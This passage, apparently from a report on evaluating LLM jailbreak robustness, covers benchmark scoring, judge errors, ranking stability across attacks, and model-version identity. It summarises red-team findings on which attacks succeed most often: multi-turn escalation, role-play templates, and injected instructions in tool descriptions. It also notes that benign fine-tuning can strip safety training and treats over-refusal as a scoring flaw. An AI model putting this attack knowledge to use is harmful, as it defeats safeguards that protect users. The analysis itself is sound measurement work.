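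The top grade has no such comparison, and a system can earn it only if the judge makes almost no false alarms. If the judge made false alarms at the 29.7% rate found on the labelled set, even a system that never gave an unsafe response would be graded Fair under attack. But at least two systems were graded Good under attack in version 0.5, so the judge must have made fewer false alarms on them than on the labelled set. The corrected figure of 81% is therefore at best an average and can't be applied to each system.

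### Averages, weights and worst cases

The overall rates in both versions give every category of harm the same weight, so sexual content counts as much as indiscriminate weapons. Different weights would change the results. In version 1.0, the average gap was 13.0 points for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation, compared with 1.4 points for hate, privacy and sexual content. But the unsafe rate under attack was lower for the first group, at 16.4%, than for the second, at 20.0%. A developer could therefore make its summary more flattering by choosing both the weights and the measure. Equal weights aren't neutral either, but they are easy to state, and easy to replace if the developer publishes the results for each category.

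Averaging over attacks is also a problem, because attackers can choose the ones that work. In version 1.0, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, nearly twice the overall average, while several other attack categories stayed below 15%. Adding more weak attacks to the suite would lower the average without making any model safer. Goel and colleagues observed this effect in version 0.5, and they say its grades do not assess risk, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

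Reporting the worst category avoids this but is more sensitive to chance. If a system had a true unsafe rate of 15% in all 11 categories and was tested with one attack on 24 requests in each, its worst category would show an unsafe rate of about 27% on average because of random variation. The worst category can also depend on the method. Grok 4.5's weakest domain differed between FAR.AI's two cost estimates.

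MLCommons doesn't publish each system's results by category, so readers of version 1.0 can't tell which category a system did worst in. Maple and colleagues plan to release these figures once they can attach margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes.

A composite score can also limit how much one component compensates for another. In the Frontier Model Forum's draft system for rating jailbreaks, the most important component is how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Tom's Hardware reports that this component sets a floor and a ceiling for the others, so a jailbreak that adds nothing can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find. The same jailbreak could get a lower rating two years later, because it is compared with existing tools and those improve.

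### One vendor's index

The security company F5 publishes a Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), in which a higher score means a more secure model. F5 argues that an attack success rate wrongly counts all attacks equally, when some do far more harm or take far more skill. CASI is supposed to reflect these differences, along with the minimum computing power a successful attack needs. These are sensible factors, but F5's explanation gives no formula or weights, so an outsider can't tell whether a five-point fall means that attacks succeeded more often, did more harm or needed less computing power.

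F5 also sells the red-teaming product that generates the scores, and its explanation of the index ends by promoting that product. The company benefits if customers conclude that models are risky and need frequent security checks, though this gives it no obvious reason to favour one model over another.

The monthly scores in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) seem more useful for comparing models within a month than for following one model over time. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 92.37 in May, 77.58 in June, 81.13 in July and 93.18 in August, yet it ranked fifth or sixth throughout. F5 Labs described the June result as part of a decline in the Qwen3.5 family, but a change in the test is the likelier explanation. A developer can't alter weights that others have already downloaded, and GPT-5.4 Nano, from a different developer, fell by 17 points in the same month. F5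 says that it adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library every month, although it may instead have changed how it ran the model.

F5 Labs' CASI table for February 2026 also lists the same ten models and scores as the one for April. This is probably a publishing mistake, but it leaves one of the two months without its own scores.

A second figure on the leaderboard, the "risk-to-performance ratio", combines CASI with a model's average score on tests of ability. Despite its name, it appears to be a weighted average. Weights of 60% for CASI and 40% for ability reproduce all twenty values in the July and August CASI tables. With those weights, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in July by 0.67 to 0.65. A buyer who cares more about security than F5 assumes, and uses weights of 70% and 30%, would have put Haiku ahead by about 0.72 to 0.70.

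### Models that refuse too much

A model that refused every request would have a safe rate of 100% with or without attack, a resilience gap of zero and, with an accurate judge, a grade of Excellent. It could also rank above useful models on a composite score that includes ability. If it scored 100 on CASI and zero on ability, F5's combined figure would be 0.60. In July, that would have put it ahead of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Mini at 0.56.

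General tests of ability also miss over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. A model may do well in mathematics and still refuse to explain how a vaccine works. Scale AI's *Fortress* tests for over-refusal by pairing each of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. It ranks models by how much potentially harmful content they produce and gives the over-refusal score beside it in brackets. A model that refused everything would top the ranking, but the bracketed score would show that it also refused harmless requests. Averaging the two scores would hide this, because a model that refused everything and a model that complied with everything would both score 50%.

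Jailbreak tests need a more specific check, because developers may train models to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues think this could improve resistance with little loss of useful abilities, and they may test for such refusals separately in future. The loss probably depends on the type of attack. Few people have a harmless reason to send a request in an unusual encoding, but many write stories and play roles with a chatbot. Role-play was also in the most effective category of attack in version 1.0. Testers could measure the loss by putting harmless requests into the same role-play templates and counting how many the model refuses.

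## Whether rankings hold across attacks and datasets

Buyers and regulators often want to compare models that different organisations tested with different attacks. Whether they can do so depends on which of these claims is true:

- **Equal scores mean equal robustness.** If Heron resists 90% of the attacks in one suite and a rival resists 90% in another, the two are equally hard to break.
- **Order is preserved.** Scores change from suite to suite, but the model that does better on one suite also does better on the others.
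- **Only results from the same suite are comparable.**

Attack suites differ so much in strength that equal scores on different suites don't mean equal robustness. Of the two automated attackers that Anthropic ran against Opus 5, for example, one usually succeeded and the other rarely did. A weaker claim is that models rank in the same order on different suites. People rely on this claim whenever they use a leaderboard to choose a model for a purpose that the leaderboard didn't test.

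### Single prompts and conversations

Safety rankings can change when testers add jailbreaks to plain harmful requests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that its rankings changed substantially when it did this. Attack success rates for Meta's Llama models, which had looked robust, rose at least several-fold, while those for Anthropic's Claude models sometimes fell.

Model rankings can also change between single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models. In the single-turn test, the attacker sent one prompt and got one reply. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could continue the conversation, reframe a refused request and escalate gradually. Each model faced 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. The table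 gives the results for nine of the models, including Amazon's Nova models.

| Model | ASR, single-turn | ASR, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
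| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Of the 36 pairs of models in the table, 13 change order between the two tests, and the rank correlation is only 0.40. The correlation across all 15 models is probably higher, because the four Claude models missing from the table had low rates in both tests.

The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite is too large to be chance. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if every attack were independent, but the multi-turn attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model. Even if each conversation counted as a single observation, Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn lead over GPT-5.4 would be 16.8 points, give or take 10.1.

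The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No Claude model had a single-turn rate above 3.64%, so GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by at most 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1. In the multi-turn test, Opus 4.6 did better, at 16.20% against 24.68%. That 8.5-point gap has a margin of error of 5.1 points if the attacks were independent, but the margin would be larger than the gap if the correlation between attacks in the same conversation was above about 0.45. The two models may therefore have tied on single prompts and differed only in conversation.

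The success rate rose in the multi-turn test for every Claude, Grok and Gemini model but fell for all three Nova models, from 64% to 29% in Nova Lite's case. If the two tests had the same goals and equally good opening prompts, extra turns shouldn't lower the success rate, because an attacker can still stop after one message. The tests probably differed in their goals too. The single-turn prompts covered areas such as profanity and specialised advice, and Cisco's team had selected some of them for their high success rates. The multi-turn categories included murder and the extraction of hidden prompts. The study therefore shows that two reasonable tests can rank models very differently, but not that the extra turns are the reason.

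Rankings may be steadier from one multi-turn attack strategy to another. Average success rates for five strategies ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play, while the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart on each strategy. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off was highly vulnerable to all five.

Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it gains if buyers decide that developers' single-turn scores aren't enough. It also chose the prompts and labelled the outcomes, and Conley and Chang give no error rate for those labels. An error rate of a few points could reorder the models at the top of the table but couldn't produce a 50-point change.

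### The same instruction in a different place

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of different goals by keeping the attack text identical. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools for banking, travel, office work and messaging. They placed each injected instruction either in a tool's output or in its description, which the agent reads before choosing a tool.

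Moving the attack text between tool outputs and tool descriptions reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%, with a 95% interval of 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank in one location was almost no help in predicting its rank in the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% through tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in tool outputs but failed on 29.4% of those in tool descriptions.

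Changing the judge's instructions seems to matter far less. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared rankings of six models under 12 differently worded judge prompts. The agreement between rankings was equivalent to about 5% of model pairs changing order. Most reversals were between models in the middle of the ranking.

For most of the 13 models, testing only tool outputs would have missed little, with a median underestimate of 1.4 points. A model's weaker location also tended to stay the same across task areas. When Sakib and colleagues used three task areas to predict the weaker location in the fourth, they were right 76.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The interval is wide, from 59.6% to 92.3%, because there were only 13 models. Similar predictions didn't work for models from a provider they hadn't yet tested.

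The effect of defences also depended on where the text was injected. On a smaller set of three models, repeating the user's request to the agent reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions was 54.6% with the defence and 51.1% without it. A developer who tested only tool outputs would have recorded a clear improvement. The experiment used one main family of injected text, so other attacks might produce different reversals.

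### Training that helps against one attack and hurts against another

Comparing a model with its own safety-trained version removes many other differences, such as size and architecture. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on the open model Qwen3-4B and on a version with extra safety training, allowing up to ten steps per request.

| Attack | ASR, Qwen3-4B | ASR, safety-trained version |
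|---|---|---|
| Another model rewords the request | 98% | 75% |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% |

The margins of error are 2 points or less, so the differences for rewording and gradient search are real on these requests. A developer who ran only the rewording attack would conclude that the training had worked, while one who ran only the gradient search would conclude that it had nearly doubled the risk. Averaged over the three attacks, the success rate rose from 73% to 75%, so someone who looked only at the average might miss both changes. For a hosted model, the rewording result would probably matter more, because attackers need the weights to run a gradient search. Anyone can download Qwen3-4B, so both results matter here.

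In the same experiments, the order held across attacks for Tulu 3, another open model. It is available at four stages of training: before any training in how to respond to users, after learning from example conversations, after learning from preferences between replies, and after a final round of reinforcement learning. Under all three attacks, the version trained on example conversations was the most robust and the original was the least. The original failed on every request, while the most robust version failed on 31% to 50% of them, depending on the attack. The two later versions also kept their order, but under gradient search they were only 2 points apart, which is within the margin of error.

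### Two searches that found the same weak points

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* gives some evidence that rankings carry over between attacks. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random and expert-built jailbreaks succeeded more often in much the same places (rank correlation 0.93). FAR.AI concludes that the expert's choices strengthened attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed, rather than uncovering different ones.

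The correlation is based on ten points, one for each combination of two models and five domains. Its 95% interval would be about 0.72 to 0.98 if the points were independent, but they aren't, because each model's five results share the same safeguards. The correlation would also be high if some domains were easier to attack in both models, even if the two searches ranked the models differently overall.

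Only one comparison really tests whether the ranking of models holds. Grok 4.5 was weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro in both searches, but two unrelated tests would put a pair of models in the same order half the time. The two models that neither search broke add a little support.

The two searches shared their components, goals and judge, so they were more like two samples from one suite than two separate suites. The result suggests that FAR.AI could draw a new set of fixed attacks and get a similar ranking, but the ranking might differ under an adaptive attack.

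### Several distances and unforeseen attacks

RobustBench keeps separate tables for different distances, and the evidence supports this. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers under l-infinity, l-2, l-1 and l-0 (the number of values the attacker changes). A different classifier came first under each distance, and the l-infinity leader was outside the top seven under the other three. Giving the attacks two or three times the budget barely changed the order within each distance.

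Real attackers may not use any of these distances. They could bend an image slightly, shift its colours or add artificial fog. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of ImageNet attacks that classifiers had not been trained on, and found that existing defences gave little protection against them.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. A raw average would mix easy and hard attacks, so they compared each result with a reference network trained specifically against that attack:

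$$\text{competitiveness ratio}=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of the tested classifier under the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist under the attack}}$$

A classifier with 40% accuracy scores 80 if the specialist has 50% accuracy. The best average score across all 180 attacks was 67.76, but the best score on a classifier's worst attack was 3.30. All 16 classifiers did worse than random guessing against their worst attack. The three with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth on the average. The worst-case ranking is more relevant if attackers are likely to find and use the most effective attack.

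*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, tested 706 robust classifiers and similarly found that robustness under the usual distances was a poor predictor of robustness to other changes, such as shifts in colour or shape. One classifier ranked 70th on the standard CIFAR-10 test but third on a combined score for altered datasets and unforeseen attacks, mainly because of its strong results against the unforeseen attacks.

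These results make sense, because nothing guarantees that adversarial training against one kind of change will help with other kinds.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

A CIFAR-10 classifier is trained to recognize only ten classes, so developers can't simply run it on ImageNet, which has a thousand. Comparing rankings across the two datasets therefore means testing whether a training method that ranks well on CIFAR-10 also ranks well when developers use it to train an ImageNet classifier.

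Robustness rankings mostly hold when a dataset is altered. Croce and colleagues found that classifiers with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on variants of it. Li and colleagues object that this finding rested on only 39 models and three variants, but their own analysis of 23 changes to the datasets, including new photographs, blur and fog, supports the same conclusion. In that analysis, robust accuracy under the l-infinity limit still fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet.

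There were exceptions. Gaussian noise reduced the average classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9 points, but it reduced one classifier's by 46 points. Noise was the main reason that classifier fell from 22nd on the standard test to 57th on the combined score.

All of these comparisons stay within CIFAR-10 or within ImageNet. *ARBiBench* compares robustness across datasets more directly, but for binarised networks, which save memory by storing their numbers very coarsely. These networks were less robust than ordinary ones on small datasets but more robust on large ones. A method's rank on CIFAR-10 therefore can't be assumed to hold on ImageNet, although binarised networks are unusual and such reversals may not be common. The attack limits for the two datasets also differ.

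### Linking scores from different suites

Comparing only results from the same suite is a sensible default, and Maple and colleagues follow it when they warn readers not to compare the resilience gaps in two versions of the MLCommons benchmark. But the rule is stricter than necessary, because some of the methods exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers can also work for models.

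**Anchor models** are reference models that testers run on both the old and new attack suites. Suppose an anchor fails on 20% of attacks in the old suite and 40% in the new one. Its odds of failure (failures divided by successes) rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. If Heron failed on 10% of the old suite, multiplying its odds by the same factor gives a predicted failure rate of about 23% on the new one.

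This assumes that the change of suite affects Heron and the anchor equally, which can be badly wrong. In Cisco's results, using GPT-5.4 as the anchor predicts a multi-turn success rate of 86% against Nova 2 Lite, but the measured rate was 7.89%. Testers can check the assumption by using several anchors from different developers. If the anchors imply very different factors, the suites can't be linked this way. The competitiveness ratio and the MLCommons grades also depend on reference models, so they share this weakness.

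**Shared items** are attacks and goals that appear in both suites. Suppose Heron fails on 30% of suite A, a rival model fails on 30% of suite B, and the suites share 50 items. If Heron fails on 10 of the shared items and the rival fails on 20, Heron is probably more robust, and the rest of suite A is probably harder than the rest of suite B. With only 50 shared items, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points.

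Here the testers must assume that the shared items work the same way in both tests, with the same judge and number of attempts, and that neither developer trained on those items. The longer an item has been public, the more likely it is to be in training data, which would make the newer model look stronger than it is.

**Item response theory** is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker together. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied it to six safety benchmarks. In their version, the probability that a model responds safely to an item is

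$$P(\text{safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability to respond safely, b is the item's difficulty, and a (always positive) is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones.

Suppose a is 1 for every item, and testers have used a common group of models to estimate a difficulty of −1 for the items in an easy suite and 1 for those in a hard suite. They run Heron, which has an ability of 0, on the easy suite and a rival with an ability of 2 on the hard one. Both respond safely 73% of the time, because θ − b is 1 in each case, but Heron would respond safely only 27% of the time on the hard suite. Testers can see this difference in robustness from the ability estimates but not from the raw scores.

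Spagliardi and colleagues found that carefully selecting test items can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, choosing six for each model produced a ranking that had a 0.91 correlation with the full results. But on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, random items worked about as well as selected ones. These correlations compare part of a benchmark with the whole, so they don't show that the ranking would hold on a different benchmark.

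This formula can link two suites only if a single ability, θ, governs performance on both. Because a is positive, the formula gives a model with a higher θ a better chance of responding safely on every item, so no choice of difficulties can reproduce a real reversal like the one between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may resist direct requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection, and suggest versions of the method with several abilities.

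The items must also keep the same difficulty for every model. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their estimates apply only to the group of models they tested. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because if models with the same training have different weak points, models from different developers probably differ even more. These errors may average out over hundreds of items, but they could distort a comparison based on six.

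All of these checks need results for individual items, but many scorecards publish only totals. AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page, from a Stanford University lab, has responses from ten test subjects to 2,001 items under five jailbreak methods, and lists each judge's decisions separately. Ten subjects are few for estimating item difficulty, since even the smallest group that Spagliardi and colleagues used had 29 models.

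### A checklist for a fair comparison

Someone comparing two models, or two versions of one model, can check the following:

- **The claim.** Name the type of attack and the use that the comparison covers. "More robust to multi-turn jailbreaks" is a claim that a test can support, while "more robust" usually isn't.
- **The test.** Use the same version of the suite, the same judge and the same attempt budget for both models. If the attacks adapt, give the attacker equal time and resources against each model.
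- **The systems.** Run both with the filters, system prompts and reasoning settings that users will have, or run both without the filters and prompts.
- **Exposure.** Find out whether either developer trained on the suite or on similar attacks, and include some new attacks that neither has seen.
- **The margin of error.** Compare results goal by goal, and don't count repeated attempts in one conversation or scenario as independent.
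- **Other attacks.** Repeat the comparison with at least one very different type of attack. If the order changes, report both results and don't average them.
- **Different suites.** If the suites differ, publish results for the shared items and for several anchor models. If the anchors disagree about how the suites relate, don't rank the models.

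## What counts as the same model version

A score describes whatever the testers ran. Anyone who wants to reuse it has to decide whether they have the same version, which could mean any of these:

- **The weight file.** Two systems are the same version if they use identical weights.
- **The deployed system.** The weights, system prompt, settings, filters and tools must all match.
- **The public name.** Anything the provider sells as "Claude Opus 5" is Claude Opus 5.

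The table applies each definition to five cases.

| Case | Same weight file? | Same deployed system? | Same public name? | Does the earlier score apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched on | Apparently | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 with safeguards switched on | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A compressed copy of an open model | No | No | Often | Sometimes |
| A fine-tuned copy | No | No | Sometimes | Unknown until tested |
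| A hosted model after a silent update | Unknown | No | Yes | Unknown until tested |

### The same weights with another setting

Grok 4.1 Fast can reason in writing before it answers, or answer at once. In tests by Conley and Chang, who describe the two configurations as "model-identical", switching reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88% to 43%. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast* lists the two modes under separate interface names, but they probably share one set of weights. Willison reported in *Grok 4 Fast* that the previous model's two modes did, and that a parameter switched between them.

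Reasoning doesn't always make a model more resistant to attack. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports results for the older Opus 4.8 with and without reasoning, which it calls extended thinking. Extended thinking reduced the share of successful prompt injections from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tests but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in web browsing. When the reasoning setting changes, a tester therefore has to run the test again rather than adjust the old score.

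Writing "default settings" in the record isn't precise enough, because defaults change. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes a new default level of reasoning effort with the release of GPT-5.5.

### The same weights with added safeguards

Opus 5 withstood every attack in Anthropic's 129 browsing scenarios with the company's strongest safeguards, called "auto mode". Auto mode combines probes, which check incoming material for planted instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With thinking on and no added safeguards, 3.70% of attacks succeeded, across 11 scenarios. If the safeguards made no difference, all 11 scenarios would change in the same direction only about once in 1,000 tests.

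Neither result describes every user. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always uses at least the probes, so no Cowork user has the configuration that scored 3.70%. The zero applies only to people who use auto mode. The rate for users with probes alone is presumably between the two, but the card has no browsing result for them.

A company that builds its own application without auto mode would still need the result for the unprotected model. Without safeguards, Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, failed on 29.7% of attempts, eight times the rate for Opus 5, but neither model failed in auto mode.

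Safeguards also have versions. In an earlier test of browser use, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A record marked only "safeguards on" could refer to either of the last two figures.

A safeguard can change which weights produce the answer. When Anthropic's filters pass a request from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, one public name refers to two sets of weights. Anthropic found that this combination behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures, but considers it safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

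### Compressed copies

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually quantised copies, with weights rounded to save memory. Rounding to 4 bits leaves sixteen possible values for each weight and shrinks the file to about a quarter of its original size. Often a third party makes the copy with a single command and checks only that it is still capable.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small open models with their quantised copies. In one test, Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply and recorded whether the model continued it. The default 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. The increase was about 19 percentage points according to Kaya's own labels, with an interval from 6 to 33.

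The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B moved in the other direction, complying with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. The copy also seemed to refuse more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the change wasn't simply an improvement in safety. The third model, a version of Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test. No 8-bit copy changed significantly after Kaya corrected for the number of comparisons.

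Two formats with the same number of bits can affect a model differently. In Qwen2.5-3B, one format averaging 5.00 bits per weight raised harmful continuations by 4.1 points, while another with the same average had no significant effect. Kaya also replaced the rounding errors with random or shuffled errors of the same size, and these had almost no effect on average. The change in behaviour therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding errors in each copy.

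A general quality check can miss such a change. When Kaya applied only half of Llama's rounding error, the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original but complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, also found that the rounding method matters. The original Qwen3-4B complied with 14.67% of 300 unsafe requests. An ordinary 4-bit copy complied with 19.00%, and a copy made with AWQ, which uses sample data to guide the rounding, complied with 11.00%. With so few requests, neither copy differs clearly from the original, but the 8-point difference between the copies is probably real. They may not have tested the same model as Kaya, because they give only the name Qwen3-4B, while Kaya specifies the release Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

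A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, seemed to become much less safe at 4 bits, with compliance rising from 56.67% to 77.56%. But 42% of the 4-bit copy's replies were highly repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's, so the judge may have counted some nonsense as compliance.

Earlier studies disagree too. An audit that Kaya cites found that refusal rates shifted by up to 57 points in some compressed copies, but by no more than 3 in copies that used one popular 4-bit format. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the evidence on rounding after training as inconclusive. It finds that quantisation-aware training, which accounts for rounding during training, reduces safety more consistently.

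### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past conversations with customers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can remove a model's safety training even when the examples contain nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened safety. Screening the examples for harmful content therefore doesn't prevent this.

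*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) suggests that safety training may depend on mechanisms that work under normal conditions but can be disturbed by even small, generic changes to the weights.

The original model's score doesn't apply to a fine-tuned copy, and one copy's score may not apply to another. Fraser and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. A company that repeats the same fine-tuning every month on new conversations should therefore test each month's weights.

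### What a hash can establish

A hash can identify a weight file because it depends on every byte. With SHA-256, a widely used method, changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash. There are about 10^77 possible SHA-256 hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

For the same reason, hashes don't measure how similarly two models behave. An 8-bit copy that refuses almost as often as the original has a completely different hash, and so does a copy that has lost its safety training. Even saving identical weights in another file format changes the hash. A new hash means the old score may no longer apply, and evaluators have to retest the model to find out.

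Two models can also behave differently even though their weight files have the same hash. Some fine-tuning methods, such as LoRA, can store their changes in a small separate file called an adapter, which the software combines with the original weights when it loads the model. The original weight file and its hash stay the same.

Outsiders can't hash a closed model's weights because they never receive the file. The provider could publish a hash, but customers see only the model's replies and can't check the hash against those. A signature on the file would show who vouched for it, but not that the provider was using that file to answer customers.

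### Hosted models that change behind a name

Providers differ in what they guarantee about a model name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model identifier refers to one fixed set of weights. Older identifiers include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated snapshot. From the 4.6 generation onwards, identifiers have no date but still refer to fixed weights.

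OpenAI's chat-latest is meant to change, because it follows the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI released or updated it four times between May and August 2026, and recommends other models for production use. If a score for chat-latest has no date, readers can't tell which model was tested.

The same identifier can refer to different systems over time. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images but kept the model's name the same. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the identifier and weights stay the same. A change to the classifiers may affect jailbreak scores more than a change to the weights.

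Providers don't always notice changes in how their models behave. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Outsiders can test for such changes statistically. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested whether replies from a hosted model and replies from a trusted copy of the weights could have come from the same distribution. They applied this test to nine companies that host Meta's Llama models. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they have to compare its current replies with its earlier ones. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with features such as word count.

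A more sensitive test uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers averaged them over several requests at each of two times and calculated

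$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here ā_i is the average log probability of token i at each time, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. The tester shuffles the requests between the two groups many times and recalculates S each time to see how large it could be by chance. If the real S is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, the model has probably changed. In controlled tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

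The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers serve particular models) for more than four months. Using a stricter threshold, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 58% chance of at least one within a year. None of the four providers whose responses they describe confirmed a change. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details.

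Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues later developed a test that needs only the text of replies. It looks for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie. Over 23 days, it detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirms that one of these changes redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

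*Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that any test based only on text can show that something changed, but not what. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers run the same model with different settings, so a test for substituted models has to allow for legitimate variation.

The tests also don't reliably show whether an attack score has changed. They might detect one step of fine-tuning that has no noticeable effect on the attack success rate, but miss a new jailbreak filter that greatly reduces that rate, because the filter doesn't change the reply to "x".

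### The minimum identity for a record

All five cases count as changes only under the definition based on the deployed system, so a record should identify that system. *Ventor-QTest* describes a hosted model by its family, checkpoint, numerical precision, settings and interface behaviour. A scorecard also needs to identify the safeguards.

For open weights, the record should let someone else rebuild the system. It needs at least:

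- the hash of every weight file, including adapters;
- the quantisation method and settings, with the hash of the original model;
- the software that runs the model, with its version;
- the chat template, which arranges the conversation into the model's input;
- the system prompt, reasoning setting and sampling settings;
- the versions of any filters and tools.

The chat template is easy to overlook. Kaya had to fix the date in Llama's template to make separate runs comparable.

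Outsiders can't rebuild a hosted system, so its record should show how the testers reached it, and when:

- the provider and the exact model identifier, including the snapshot behind any alias;
- the dates on which testing began and ended;
- the system prompt and every setting the testers chose;
- the safeguards in use, with version numbers if the provider gives them, and any other model that may answer instead;
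- reference samples for a change-detection test, from the beginning and end of testing.

If the two reference samples differ, the system may have changed during the test, and the score may describe a mixture of versions. Later testers can compare a fresh sample with the saved ones. Developers of closed models can also record a hash of the weights, which an auditor with access to the weights file could check.

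### When to test again

Under this strict definition, a hosted system may become a new version every few weeks, and few testers could afford to repeat every attack each time. I suggest recording every change but matching the amount of retesting to the type of change:

| Change | Testing needed before reusing the score |
|---|---|
| Further training, fine-tuning or quantisation below 8 bits | All attack suites |
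| New reasoning setting or system prompt | All attack suites |
| New filter, safeguard or tool | Every suite that the change could affect |
| 8-bit copy, new serving software or an unexplained alarm | A short paired check, then all suites if it fails |
| No known change to a hosted system | The same short check at regular intervals |

In a paired check, the tester runs the same goals on both systems, or compares new results with saved ones, and measures the change in the overall success rate. Individual results often change even when the rate doesn't. In the test where Kaya supplied the start of the reply, the judge's verdict on the 8-bit copies changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the success rate did not change significantly.

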